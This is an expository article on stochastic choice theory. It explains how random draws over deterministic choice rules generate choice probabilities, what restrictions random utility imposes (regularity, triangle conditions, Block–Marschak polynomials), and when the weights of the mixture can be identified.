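# Random choice rules produced by drawing a deterministic choice rule at random, and what this does and does not imply for behaviour

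## How can a random draw over deterministic rules produce random choices?

Stochastic choice theory, a field shared by economics and mathematical psychology, studies choices that vary although the options stay the same. The variation can be within one person, as when a shopper takes tea from a shelf on Monday and coffee from the same shelf on Tuesday, or across people, as when half the diners in a restaurant order chicken and half order steak. Researchers summarise such behaviour as probabilities and then ask what process could have generated them. One long-standing account holds that every choice follows a rule that settles in advance what to take from each set of options, and that chance only determines which rule is in force. The account's implications for observable behaviour are hard to work out, especially when two people choose side by side, and economists settled some of them only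 in the 2020s.

### Menus, rules and mixtures

A menu is the set of alternatives from which a person must pick exactly one. A deterministic choice rule, or choice function, fixes one choice from every menu. These choices need not follow a ranking of the alternatives. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (Caliari and Petri, 2024) uses an example from the decision theorists Luce and Raiffa, in which a dinner guest chooses chicken when the only other dish is steak, but chooses steak when frogs' legs are also available. Someone who always chose the highest-ranked dish available would not switch from chicken to steak because a third dish was added. The guest's habit is still a deterministic choice rule, since it fixes a choice from every menu. Three dishes form three menus of two and one menu of three, which allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 such rules, and only six of them come from a ranking.

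A probabilistic choice rule gives, for every menu, the probability that each alternative is chosen. Researchers can estimate it by counting how often each alternative is chosen from each menu. Because the rule treats each menu separately, it does not show how a person's choices from different menus are related. Chambers and Echenique (2016), in *Stochastic Choice*, illustrate this with two shops. The sales figures show how many customers bought Italian wine in the wine shop and how many bought French cheese in the cheese shop, but not whether the people who bought the French product in one shop bought the Italian product in the other.

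A mixture is a probability distribution over deterministic choice rules that stays the same whatever menu the person faces. The probability of choosing an alternative from a menu is the total probability of the rules that choose it from that menu. Filiz-Ozbay and Masatlioglu (2021), in *Progressive Random Choice*, call this a random choice model and allow any deterministic rule in the draw, rational or not. Stoye (2018), in *Revealed Stochastic Preference*, describes the process in two steps, first drawing a "choice type" from a fixed distribution and then carrying out whatever that type chooses.

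### What the draw stands for

Economists usually interpret the draw in one of two ways. On the population reading, each person always follows one rule, and choices look random because people differ and the observer does not know who is choosing. On the single-person reading, one individual draws a new rule for each choice. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, cite experiments going back to 1969 in which individuals gave different answers to what looked like the same question, even after a very short interval. They mention mistakes and a taste for randomising as possible causes.

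The cause may also lie outside the chooser's head. *Correlated Choice* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and Turansick, 2021) points out that umbrella purchases look random to an economist who has no weather data, although every buyer has seen the weather. It also lists many rival explanations of random choice, including shifting attention, learning and deliberate randomisation. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) allows either that a person's behaviour is inherently probabilistic or that it is deterministic and the modeller has only partial information about it. The definition of a mixture is compatible with all of these explanations.

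The mathematics is the same on both readings, but the weights mean slightly different things. In a population where each person has a fixed rule, a weight of 0.4 on a rule means that 40 percent of people would follow it on every menu, and a researcher could check this by offering the same people other menus. When one person's rule lasts for a single occasion, only the rule's choice from the menu offered has any effect. The rest of the rule describes what that person would have chosen from other menus on that occasion.

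Both readings require the mixture to stay the same from menu to menu. Suppose a box holds cards, each with a complete rule written on it. The chooser draws a card, looks at the menu and does what the card prescribes. The mix of cards in the box must not depend on the menu. An experimenter can ensure this by assigning menus at random, but it may not hold in sales data. If wine lovers visit the wine shop and different people visit the cheese shop, the two sets of sales figures come from different populations, and a single mixture may not account for both. A similar problem arises with British household spending, because a household's total budget may be related to its tastes. Kitamura and Stoye (2016) adjust for this statistically in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*.

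### Ann and her two menus

Take one chooser, Ann, who faces either the menu {a, b} or the menu {v, w}. A deterministic rule for Ann is a pair of answers. The rule (a, w), for instance, means that she takes a from {a, b} and w from {v, w}. With two possible answers on each menu she has four rules in all. Kashaev, Plávala and Aguiar (2024), in *Entangled vs. Separable Choice*, use the same pair of menus and set the rules out as the columns of a matrix of zeros and ones:

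| | (a, w) | (b, w) | (a, v) | (b, v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a from {a, b} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b from {a, b} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| w from {v, w} | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| v from {v, w} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each column of this matrix, A, is a deterministic rule written as a probabilistic one, with every probability equal to 0 or 1. Ann must take exactly one thing from each menu, so every column has a single 1 in the top two rows and a single 1 in the bottom two.

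Now let ν (the Greek letter nu) stand for the list of weights on the four rules, and ρ (rho) for Ann's probabilistic choice rule, the list of her four choice probabilities. Then

ρ = Aν.

To multiply A by ν, go along a row, multiply each entry by the weight of its column, and add up the results. Since every entry is 0 or 1, this just adds together the weights of the rules that make the choice in question. Suppose the weights are 0.4 on (a, w), 0.1 on (b, w), 0.2 on (a, v) and 0.3 on (b, v). The four rows give:

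- ρ(a) = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6
- ρ(b) = 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4
- ρ(w) = 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5
- ρ(v) = 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5

Every card in the box has a definite answer on it, so Ann's choices vary only because the card drawn varies. An observer who offers her the menu {a, b} a thousand times will see her take a on about 600 occasions, and might well conclude, wrongly, that she tosses a slightly loaded coin. The observer learns ρ but never sees ν, and other weights would have produced the same four numbers.

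### Corners and inequalities

In Ann's case, a draw like this can produce any probabilistic choice rule. The probability of b is 1 − ρ(a) and the probability of v is 1 − ρ(w), so ρ(a) and ρ(w) describe her choice rule completely. On a graph with ρ(a) on the horizontal axis and ρ(w) on the vertical axis, the deterministic rules (a, w), (b, w), (a, v) and (b, v) are the corners of a square, at (1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0). Ann's own probabilities put her inside it, at (0.6, 0.5). A mixture is a weighted average of the corners, and these averages are exactly the points on or inside the square.

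The square is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside. It can be described by its four corners or by the four inequalities that give its edges: ρ(a) ≥ 0, ρ(a) ≤ 1, ρ(w) ≥ 0 and ρ(w) ≤ 1. In terms of all four probabilities, these bounds mean that no probability is negative and that the probabilities within each menu sum to one. A theorem that goes back to Weyl and Minkowski, which Kitamura and Stoye use in a version for cones, guarantees that any set built by averaging finitely many corners can also be described by a finite list of linear inequalities.

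To show that a probabilistic rule belongs to the set, it is enough to find weights on the corners that produce it, as the weights 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 do for Ann's rule. To show that a rule does not belong, it is enough to find one inequality that it violates. Trying mixtures of the corners one by one could not show this, because there are infinitely many.

Ann's square makes the inequalities look trivial, so consider what happens when a theory forbids one of her rules, say (a, w). The square loses its top right corner and shrinks to a triangle. The only permitted rule that takes a is now (a, v), so the weight on (a, v) must equal ρ(a). By the same reasoning the weight on (b, w) must equal ρ(w). That leaves 1 − ρ(a) − ρ(w) for the rule (b, v), and a weight cannot be negative. Hence

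ρ(a) + ρ(w) ≤ 1.

This restricts behaviour, and Ann violates the restriction because 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. No mixture of the three remaining rules yields her probabilities, even though her choices from either menu look ordinary on their own.

Kitamura and Stoye derive the same triangle from consumer demand. Their consumers face two sets of prices, and the budget lines cross, so part of each line lies below the other. A consumer who picks a bundle on the lower part of one line could have bought it under the other budget with money to spare, and so would have been better off there. Nobody with stable preferences can do this under both budgets, since each budget would then have to be better than the other. This rules out one of the four patterns of choice, so the population shares of consumers choosing on the two lower parts cannot sum to more than one.

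The forbidden rule also shows why the draw may not depend on the menu. Suppose Ann follows (a, v) whenever she faces {a, b}, and (b, w) whenever she faces {v, w}. She then always chooses a from the first menu and w from the second, so ρ(a) + ρ(w) = 2, even though she never uses the forbidden rule. If the mixture can change with the menu, no inequality linking choices across menus has to hold. When all four rules are available, as Kashaev and colleagues note, requiring the same mixture for both menus does not restrict Ann's choices. The requirement becomes substantial only once the data include a second person's choices.

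The general way to find such bounds is to take any sum of choice probabilities, with repetitions allowed, and work out the largest value that a permitted deterministic rule can give it. No mixture can exceed that value, because an average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it. For the sum ρ(a) + ρ(w), Ann's four rules give 2, 1, 1 and 0. The bound is 2 if the rule (a, w) is permitted, which excludes nothing, and 1 if it is not, which gives the triangle's inequality again. Economists call the full collection of these bounds the axiom of revealed stochastic preference, after McFadden and Richter. Stoye proves in a single paragraph that the collection is complete, meaning that any probabilistic rule that respects every bound is a mixture of permitted rules. There are infinitely many bounds, but a finite number of them imply the rest, and these are hard to find.

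How hard the inequalities are to find depends on the corners. If one person faces ten menus of two alternatives each and may use any rule, there are 1,024 corners but only twenty inequalities, two for each menu. Restricting the rules can make the inequalities much harder to find. Kitamura and Stoye consider three budgets that intersect as much as possible. Apart from nonnegativity and adding-up, five inequalities bound the set. Three compare budgets in pairs and have the same form as the triangle's inequality. The other two involve all three budgets and do not follow from the pairwise ones, so comparing budgets two at a time would miss them. In the household data, the largest matrix has 78 rows and 336,467 columns, and Kitamura and Stoye could not compute its inequalities. Their test instead uses the corners to measure how far the estimated probabilities lie from the nearest mixture.

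A model can therefore be tested without writing down its inequalities, but it is much harder to understand that way. A theory of choice is normally stated as a list of permitted rules, which are the corners, while its restrictions on behaviour are inequalities. Finding out what a model implies therefore means deriving the inequalities from the corners. *Dynamic and Stochastic Rational Behavior* (Kashaev, Aguiar and colleagues, 2023) notes, crediting Kitamura and Stoye, that decision theorists would call the list of inequalities an axiomatic characterisation of the model. With Ann alone and all her rules allowed, we could read the inequalities off the square. If we add a second chooser, Bob, who faces the same two menus, each corner becomes a pair of rules, one for each person. There are sixteen such pairs, in a space with too many dimensions to draw. Which inequalities follow from the random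 draw for one person, and which follow for two?

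## Does the draw by itself restrict one person's choices?

If one person may draw any deterministic choice rule, the only restrictions on their choice probabilities are that they cannot be negative and must add up to one within each menu. The proof constructs one mixture of deterministic rules that produces the given probabilities, but many other mixtures would work just as well.

### Every probabilistic rule is a mixture

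Drawing a deterministic choice rule at random always produces a random choice rule. The probability of choosing an alternative from a menu is the sum of the weights on the rules that pick it, and this sum can't be negative because no weight is. Each rule picks exactly one alternative from the menu, so the probabilities within a menu add up to the total weight of all the rules, which is one.

For the other direction, take any list of numbers that satisfies these two conditions. We need a mixture that produces it. Suppose the chooser settles the answer to each menu by a separate lottery, independent of the others, in which each alternative wins with its own choice probability. Once every menu has an answer, the answers together form a deterministic rule. Because the lotteries are independent, the weight on a rule is the product of the probabilities of the choices it prescribes. Write ρ(x, A)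 for the probability of choosing x from menu A, and c(A) for the choice that rule c makes from A. With K menus, the weight is

ν(c) = ρ(c(A₁), A₁) × ρ(c(A₂), A₂) × … × ρ(c(A_K), A_K).

None of these weights is negative, and they produce the right choice probabilities. The weights of the rules that pick x from A all share the factor ρ(x, A), and these rules include every combination of choices from the other menus. The products of the probabilities of those other choices sum to one, because the probabilities within each menu do. The weights of these rules therefore add up to ρ(x, A). Summing over all the alternatives in A shows that all the weights add up to one.

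Ann takes a with probability 0.6 and w with probability 0.5, so this construction gives the rule (a, w) a weight of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The rule (a, v) also gets 0.3, and (b, w) and (b, v) get 0.2 each. Her box of cards had weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 on these four rules, in that order, but the two mixtures produce the same behaviour.

The construction needs every rule to be available, because it usually gives some probability to every combination of answers, including those, like the dinner guest's, that fit no ranking. If a theory excludes some of these rules, as random utility does by allowing only those that follow a ranking, the proof no longer works and the theory can restrict choices further.

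The result can also be stated geometrically. A simplex is the set of all ways of dividing a total of one among a fixed number of alternatives. It is a line segment for two alternatives, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. The two conditions require the probabilities for each menu to lie in that menu's simplex, and they do not link one menu to another. A probabilistic rule is therefore any choice of one point from each simplex, and the set of all such rules is the product of the simplices. Ann's square is the product of two segments. A menu of two and a menu of three would give a prism, the product of a segment and a triangle. Each corner of the product combines one corner from every simplex, so it represents a rule that chooses one alternative for certain from each menu. The corners are therefore the deterministic rules, and their weighted averages fill the whole shape.

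### Why a draw that depends on the menu goes unnoticed

Suppose Ann uses a different box of cards for each menu instead of a single mixture. Her choice probabilities still satisfy nonnegativity and adding-up, so by the proof some single mixture also produces them. If she switches between (a, v) and (b, w) according to the menu, as in the earlier example, she chooses exactly as someone who always follows (a, w) would, and no number of observations of her choice frequencies could tell the two apart.

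Even if the wine shop and the cheese shop have no customers in common, some single mixture of rules fits both shops' sales figures perfectly, provided that every rule is allowed. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the same kind of people shop in both. Anyone who wants to use the mixture's weights must still assume a single population, because a statement such as "40 percent of people would take a from one menu and w from the other" makes sense only under that assumption.

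### How much the probabilities leave open

Starting from the weights in Ann's box, we can move the same amount of weight out of each of (b, w) and (a, v) and into each of (a, w) and (b, v). The probability of a does not change, because (a, w) gains what (a, v) loses, and the other three probabilities stay the same for similar reasons. We can continue until the weight on (b, w) reaches zero, which leaves (a, w) with 0.5. We can also shift weight the other way until the weight on (b, v) reaches zero, which leaves (a, w) with 0.1. All four mixtures below give Ann the same choice probabilities.

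| Rule | Least weight on (a, w) | Independent lotteries | Ann's box | Most weight on (a, w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, w) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| (b, w) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| (a, v) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| (b, v) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The limits 0.1 and 0.5 are the Fréchet bounds, which say how much two events must overlap, and how much they can, when only their separate probabilities are known. For Ann they are

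max{0, ρ(a) + ρ(w) − 1} ≤ ν(a, w) ≤ min{ρ(a), ρ(w)}.

On the population reading, if 600 of 1,000 people would take a and 500 would take w, at least 100 people must do both, because 600 and 500 add up to 1,100. At most 500 can do both, because only 500 would take w.

Caliari and Petri apply the lower bound to any number of menus. With K menus, the weight on a rule is at least the sum of the probabilities of its choices minus K − 1, or zero if that is negative. The bound soon becomes uninformative as menus are added. If someone picks a favourite alternative 90 percent of the time from each of ten menus, the sum is 9 and K − 1 is also 9, so the bound is zero. This person may never follow the rule "always take the favourite". They could instead draw from ten equally likely rules, each of which picks the favourite from all but one menu, with a different exception for each rule.

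If every rule is allowed, the probabilities determine the mixture only when the choice is uncertain from at most one menu. For example, if Ann always took a, both bounds on (a, w) would equal ρ(w). If choices from two or more menus are uncertain, the independent lotteries put positive weight on every combination of possible answers, so a shift like the one above is possible.

The gap between the number of free weights and the number of free choice probabilities widens with more alternatives. With three alternatives and every menu observed, there are 24 deterministic rules. A mixture of them has 23 free weights, since the weights sum to one. The data give five free probabilities, one from each of the three pairs and two from the menu of three. When every choice probability is positive, the weights can vary in 18 independent directions without changing any of these probabilities.

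The mixtures that fit the same data can describe very different people. In an example from Caliari and Petri, half of a population ranks chicken above steak above frogs' legs, and the other half ranks steak above chicken above frogs' legs. In a second population, half switch from chicken to steak when frogs' legs are added, like the dinner guest, and half do the opposite. Both populations split evenly between chicken and steak whenever both are available, and neither ever chooses frogs' legs. Everyone in the first population has a stable ranking and nobody in the second does, so advice on what to serve them would rest on an assumption that cannot be tested with the choice frequencies. If the first population is split 51 to 49 instead, the lower bound rises above zero, but only enough to imply that at least 2 percent of people must follow the first ranking.

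Restricting which rules may appear together can make the mixture unique. Filiz-Ozbay and Masatlioglu suppose that the alternatives have a known order, such as how green a policy is or how tempting a dish is. They also suppose that the rules in a mixture can be lined up so that, from every menu, each rule chooses an alternative at least as high in that order as the previous rule does. They prove that every probabilistic rule has exactly one such mixture. With three alternatives, that mixture uses at most six of the 24 deterministic rules.

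If a ranks above b and w above v, the method applied to Ann gives the lowest rule, (b, v), as much weight as possible. That is 0.4, which uses up the probability of b. It then gives (a, v) a weight of 0.1, which uses up the probability of v, and (a, w) the remaining 0.5. This is the last column of the table. If v ranks above w instead, the method gives the first column. The answer is unique once the order is fixed, but here the choice of order moves the weight on (a, w) from one end of its range to the other, so trusting the answer requires a good reason to believe in the order.

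### Recording choices from several menus together

Better data would remove the need for such an assumption. If the same people choose from both menus and the researcher keeps their answers together, the share who take a and w is the weight on (a, w). Dardanoni, Manzini and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Choice Data*, study data of this kind, which give the joint distribution of a group's choices across a collection of menus and so add the correlations between menus to the ordinary choice probabilities. They show that suitable data reveal people's preferences and other features of their thinking at the same time, even when people differ in both. An earlier paper by Dardanoni and co-authors used only choice probabilities and, according to Caliari and Petri, had to assume either that everyone had the same preferences or that the distribution of preferences was already known.

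The number of menus the researcher must record together depends on which rules are allowed. If any rule is allowed, the researcher needs all of them, because two rules can differ on a single menu. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) finds that fewer are needed for choices between gambles when preferences are restricted. For weighted utility, a generalisation of expected utility, joint choices from three menus of two gambles each are enough. Under expected utility, ordinary choice probabilities are enough, provided that the menus include mixtures of gambles. For example, someone who must choose one gamble from each of two menus, and will then play one of the two at random, picks their favourite from each. Their single choice from this combined menu therefore reveals what they would have chosen from both.

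Joint records can identify the weights on the rules only if both answers come from the same draw. This condition holds in a population where each person has a fixed rule. But if Ann draws a new card for every decision, her answer to {a, b} comes from one card and her answer to {v, w} from another. When the draws are independent, the joint frequencies will be 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, as in the second column of the table, whatever the weights in her box, so a researcher would be wrong to take them for the weights on her rules.

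### Can data show that people really randomise?

De Paula and Tamer (2026), in *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes*, show why watching the same person face the same menu repeatedly does not settle whether that person randomises. They study decisions such as whether to enrol in a programme, and they give each person a stable probability of enrolling under each set of circumstances. If each person is observed only once, a model with fixed decisions can reproduce the same average behaviour. In that model, each person has a random number between 0 and 1 for every set of circumstances, drawn in advance, and enrols if the number is no larger than the enrolment probability. The decision is therefore fixed once the numbers are drawn. This is the independent-lottery argument, with the lotteries held before anyone chooses.

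The same idea works for a panel, in which the researcher observes each person on several occasions. Suppose everyone in a population tosses a loaded coin on each of two days and takes a from {a, b} with probability 0.6. Then 36 percent of people take a twice, 24 percent take a and then b, 24 percent take b and then a, and 16 percent take b twice. In a second population, nobody tosses a coin. Each person instead carries a card with a fixed answer for each day, and the four cards occur in the same proportions. The two populations produce identical data. De Paula and Tamer point out that the same construction works for a panel of any finite length, by drawing each person's whole path of choices at the start and treating it as fixed. This treats {a, b} on the first day and {a, b} on the second day as different menus, so a path is a deterministic rule that gives one choice from each menu.

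A panel can still refute the narrower claim that each person always gives the same answer to {a, b}, since anyone who switches is a counterexample. To measure how much of the variation in choices comes from lasting differences between people, De Paula and Tamer must also assume that each person's probability of choosing a stays the same over time, that earlier choices do not affect later ones, and that the chance element is independent from one occasion to the next. Under these assumptions, a person who chooses a with probability p switches between two occasions with probability 2p(1 − p). If 60 percent of choices are a, the switching rate is 48 percent when everyone has the same probability and zero when everyone has a fixed answer. An observed rate of 24 percent would mean that half of the variation comes from lasting differences.

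These assumptions can fail in ways that distort the result. For example, habit also makes people repeat their choices, and under this method it would look like a lasting difference in taste. The assumptions imply that the order of a person's choices under unchanged circumstances should not matter, which can be tested. In the example, a followed by b should be as common as b followed by a. If it is not, at least one assumption is false, although the test does not show which.

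A record of people's choices therefore supports neither the claim that they randomise nor the claim that every choice is predetermined. Surveys are another source of evidence. De Paula and Tamer cite some in which respondents, asked how likely they were to enter an occupation or buy a service, often gave answers strictly between 0 and 100 percent. Such answers fit randomisation, but they also fit a person whose choice is already fixed and who does not yet know what it is.

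When experiments also let people randomise, many choose a mixture of two gambles over either gamble alone, which expected utility theory does not allow as a strict preference. Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, ran a two-part experiment to find out why. Fewer than 15 percent of observations were consistent with preferences that would make mixing attractive in itself, while about 75 percent were consistent with stochastic choice. This is evidence against a taste for randomising as the main explanation, but not against the random draw of a deterministic rule, because a fresh draw at each decision can produce stochastic choice.

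## What is added when only rational rules may be drawn?

One person's choice probabilities can contradict a theory only if the theory rules out some deterministic rules. The best-known such theory is random utility, which mixes only rules that follow a strict ranking of the alternatives, without ties. Each rule chooses the highest-ranked alternative on every menu. The probability of choosing x from a menu is the total weight of the rankings that put x above everything else on it. The word "utility" comes from representing a ranking by numbers, with higher numbers for better alternatives.

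Random utility adds no restriction in Ann's case. Her menus {a, b} and {v, w} share no alternative, so each of her four rules fits some ranking. For instance, the rule (a, w) fits the ranking a, w, b, v. Random utility restricts behaviour only when menus overlap so that some combinations of choices fit no ranking. If a researcher observes choices from every menu that three alternatives can form, only six of the 24 possible rules fit a ranking.

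### Adding an alternative to the menu

Anyone who ranks x highest among x, y and z also ranks x above y. Everyone who takes x from {x, y, z} must therefore take x from {x, y} as well, so

ρ(x, {x, y, z}) ≤ ρ(x, {x, y}).

Economists call this condition regularity. It means that adding an alternative to a menu never raises the probability of choosing another alternative, and it applies whenever one menu contains another.

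Suppose 30 percent of people choose x from {x, y} and 40 percent choose x from {x, y, z}. At least 10 percent must choose y from the smaller menu and x from the larger one, as the dinner guest does with steak as x, chicken as y and frogs' legs as z. No ranking produces this switch, so a mixture of rational rules cannot produce these percentages. An unrestricted mixture can, for example with a weight of 0.3 on rules that choose x from both menus, 0.1 on rules that switch from y to x, and 0.6 on rules that choose x from neither menu.

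A violation of regularity therefore means that some people follow no ranking, or that the mixture changed with the menu. Even if choice probabilities satisfy regularity and every other condition in this section's theory, that is much weaker evidence about individuals. Caliari and Petri prove that whenever a mixture gives every ranking some weight, its choice probabilities could also come from a population in which some people follow no ranking. If preferences are sufficiently uncorrelated, the same probabilities could come from a population in which nobody follows a ranking.

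### Choices from pairs

Regularity has no force when the data cover only pairs, because no pair contains another. Random utility still has implications, since rankings are transitive. Anyone who ranks x above z must rank x above y, or y above z, or both. Hence

ρ(x, {x, z}) ≤ ρ(x, {x, y}) + ρ(y, {y, z}).

This is the triangle condition, which has the same form as the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour through a third point. With the alternatives relabelled, it becomes a limit on cycles:

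ρ(x, {x, y}) + ρ(y, {y, z}) + ρ(z, {x, z}) ≤ 2.

The shares of people who choose x over y, y over z and z over x can sum to at most 2, because a ranking can satisfy at most two of these three preferences. If each share is 80 percent, the sum is 2.4 and no mixture of rankings fits. A mixture of rankings can still produce a cycle of smaller majorities. If a third of people rank the alternatives in the order x, y, z, a third in the order y, z, x and a third in the order z, x, y, then two thirds prefer x to y, two thirds y to z and two thirds z to x, although every individual has a consistent ranking.

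Stoye notes that, for data on pairs, the triangle conditions are complete for up to five alternatives. Larger sets need further inequalities. Doignon and Saito (2022), in *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes*, cite a 1989 proof that no finite set of simple conditions suffices for every number of alternatives. They consider a manageable list out of reach because a related problem is NP-hard, meaning no known fast method solves every case. Kono, Saito and Sandroni (2023), in *Axiomatization of Random Utility Model with Unobservable Alternatives*, say that researchers had been searching for a complete list without redundant inequalities since the 1980s.

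### The axiom of revealed stochastic preference

Regularity and the triangle condition are both special cases of McFadden and Richter's axiom, under which no sum of choice probabilities can exceed the largest value that a permitted rule gives that sum.

No ranking yields both the choice of x from {x, y, z} and the choice of y from {x, y}, so the probabilities of these two choices cannot sum to more than one. Regularity follows from this bound. In the failing case, the sum is 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1.

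Every mixture satisfies the axiom. To show that every other probabilistic rule violates it somewhere, Stoye starts from the fact that the mixtures form a convex set of a kind that a flat surface can separate from any point outside it. For any rule outside the set, there are therefore coefficients, one for each choice probability, that give that rule a larger weighted sum than any permitted rule.

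These coefficients may be negative or fractional, whereas the axiom's sums count each choice probability a whole number of times. Three adjustments close the gap:

1. Add the same constant to every coefficient until none is negative. This raises every weighted sum equally, because the choice probabilities always add up to the number of menus.
2. Replace each coefficient by a nearby fraction, close enough that the outside point still has the larger sum.
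3. Multiply all the coefficients by a common denominator to make them whole numbers.

Each coefficient is now the number of times to count a choice probability, and the resulting sum violates the axiom. The argument does not depend on rankings, so it applies to any set of permitted rules and any collection of menus.

### Block–Marschak polynomials

If the data cover every menu, a short list of inequalities is available. For each person and each alternative x, the largest menu from which they would choose x consists of x and everything they rank below it. Let q(x, B) be the share of people for whom this largest menu is B. A person chooses x from a menu A exactly when their largest menu for x contains A, so ρ(x, A) is the sum of q(x, B) over all menus B that contain A.

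This relation also works in reverse. For the full set, q(x, X) is simply ρ(x, X), the share of people who rank x first. For smaller menus, we subtract the shares already found for the larger ones. The result is

q(x, A) = Σ (−1)^|B∖A| ρ(x, B),

where the sum runs over all menus B that contain A, and |B∖A| is the number of alternatives in B that are not in A. These alternating sums are the Block–Marschak polynomials. Each one measures the weight of the rankings that put everything outside A above x, and x above everything else in A.

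With four alternatives w, x, y and z, for example,

q(x, {x, y}) = ρ(x, {x, y}) − ρ(x, {x, y, z}) − ρ(x, {w, x, y}) + ρ(x, {w, x, y, z}).

This is the share of people who rank both w and z above x, and x above y. The last term corrects for double counting, because both subtractions remove the people who rank x first.

Regularity does not guarantee that this share is nonnegative. Suppose 50 percent of people choose x from every pair that includes it, 30 percent from every menu of three that includes it, and 5 percent from the full menu, with the other alternatives always splitting the rest equally. These choices satisfy regularity. Adding either z or w to {x, y} reduces the percentage of people who choose x by 20 points, but adding both reduces it by 45. Under random utility, people who stop choosing x when both are added must rank z or w above x, so they can make up at most 40 percent of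 the population. The polynomial is 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.05 = −0.05, so no mixture of rankings fits these choices.

Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, introduced the polynomials and showed that, under random utility, those for pairs are nonnegative. Jean-Claude Falmagne extended this result to all menus in 1978 and proved the converse, that if no polynomial is negative, some mixture of rankings produces the choice probabilities. Salvador Barberá and Prasanta Pattanaik published a similar proof in 1986. For three alternatives, the condition that no polynomial is negative is equivalent to regularity.

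Samuel Fiorini found a shorter proof in 2004 by treating the polynomials as flows through a network. The network has a point for every set of alternatives, including the empty set. A ranking is a route from the full set to the empty set that removes the best alternative first, then the second best, and so on. The link that removes x from A carries the flow q(x, A). The flow into every intermediate point equals the flow out of it because the probabilities within each menu add up to one.

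If no flow is negative, we can find the weights one route at a time. We pick a route with positive flow on every link, give its ranking a weight equal to the smallest of those flows, and subtract that amount from every link on the route. Since the flows still balance, another such route exists as long as any flow remains. Each step reduces the flow on at least one link to zero, so the procedure ends after finitely many steps.

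The theorem needs complete data. Kono and colleagues consider a city where researchers can infer the number of bus and train users from revenues, but nobody records how many people walk and how many drive. The polynomials that researchers can still compute must be nonnegative, but this is no longer enough. For certain groups of points in the network, the observed outflow must also not exceed the inflow, so a polynomial can be too large as well as too small. Economists often merge all unobserved alternatives into a single "outside option", which overlooks these additional conditions.

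### Recovering the weights

With three alternatives, random utility determines the mixture completely. Write xyz for the ranking with x first, y second and z third. The people who take y from {y, z} have the ranking xyz, yxz or yzx. Those who take y from {x, y, z} have the ranking yxz or yzx. Subtracting leaves

ν(xyz) = ρ(y, {y, z}) − ρ(y, {x, y, z}).

If 60 percent choose y from {y, z} and 45 percent choose it from {x, y, z}, then 15 percent choose y only when x is unavailable, so they have the ranking xyz. The same calculation gives the weights of the other five rankings, so the representation is unique. But when all 24 rules are available, the weights can vary in 18 independent directions.

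This uniqueness no longer holds once there is a fourth alternative. In Peter Fishburn's 1998 example, half of one population ranks the alternatives abcd and half ranks them badc. In a second population, half ranks them abdc and half bacd. Both populations split evenly between a and b whenever both are on the menu. If only one of them is available, everyone takes it. From {c, d}, half take c and half take d. The two populations therefore have the same choice probabilities on every menu, even though they have no ranking in common.

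Everyone who prefers a to b also prefers c to d in the first population, but d to c in the second. A shop that ran out of both a and b could not tell from its choice frequencies whether customers who used to buy a would want c or d. Ann's data also do not show how her answer to {a, b} is related to her answer to {v, w}.

Suppose that two rankings in a mixture have the same alternatives at the top, but in a different order, and also order the remaining alternatives differently. Exchanging their lower parts creates two new rankings, and moving equal amounts of weight from the old pair to the new pair leaves every choice probability unchanged. Turansick (2021), in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*, proves that the representation is unique exactly when the mixture contains no such pair. For example, a population split between abcd and bacd has a unique representation, because both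 rankings end in cd and exchanging their lower parts creates no new rankings.

The exchange needs at least two alternatives in each part, so uniqueness can fail only with four or more. Logit, the standard model for estimating demand, gives each alternative a positive number and makes its choice probability proportional to that number. The mixture behind it gives positive weight to every ranking, so with four or more alternatives other mixtures always fit equally well. Turansick shows that the data determine which rankings are in the mixture only when they also determine the weights, so when the weights are not unique, researchers cannot recover even the list of rankings.

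Researchers can make the weights unique by ruling out rankings in advance, but they have to rule out a great many. In *The limits of identification in discrete choice*, Chambers and Turansick show that a model with n alternatives can allow at most (n − 2)2ⁿ⁻¹ + 2 rankings if different mixtures of them must always give different choice probabilities.

| Alternatives | Possible rankings | Most rankings a model with unique weights can allow |
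|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 18 |
| 5 | 120 | 50 |
| 6 | 720 | 130 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 1,794 |

The maximum follows from the fact that data covering all menus contain (n − 2)2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 free choice probabilities, while a mixture has one fewer free weight than it has rankings. To stay within this maximum with nine alternatives, a model must exclude more than 99.5 percent of all rankings. Staying below the maximum does not ensure uniqueness, since even mixtures of Fishburn's four rankings are not unique. It therefore also matters which rankings a model excludes, and choice frequencies alone cannot justify that selection.

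### Choosing between gambles

Gambles are an exception, because it is natural to restrict how people rank them. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that if everyone maximises expected utility (the average of the prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities), choice frequencies determine the mixture uniquely. Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, examines how far this result extends when the prizes are sums of money and everyone prefers a better chance of a larger sum.

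Gambles over three prizes can be drawn as points in a triangle, and a preference as a set of indifference curves in it. Under expected utility, these curves are parallel straight lines. Choices between one gamble and others close to it reveal how the slope of the line through that gamble varies across the population. Because each person's lines are parallel, this is enough to recover the mixture.

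Under betweenness preferences, indifference lines are straight but their slopes can differ. Researchers can still recover the distribution of slopes at each gamble, but not how a person's slopes at different gambles are related. Lin takes two preferences that share the indifference line through the middle prize and swaps their indifference lines below it. A population split evenly between the two new preferences has the same choice frequencies as one split evenly between the old ones, as in Fishburn's example.

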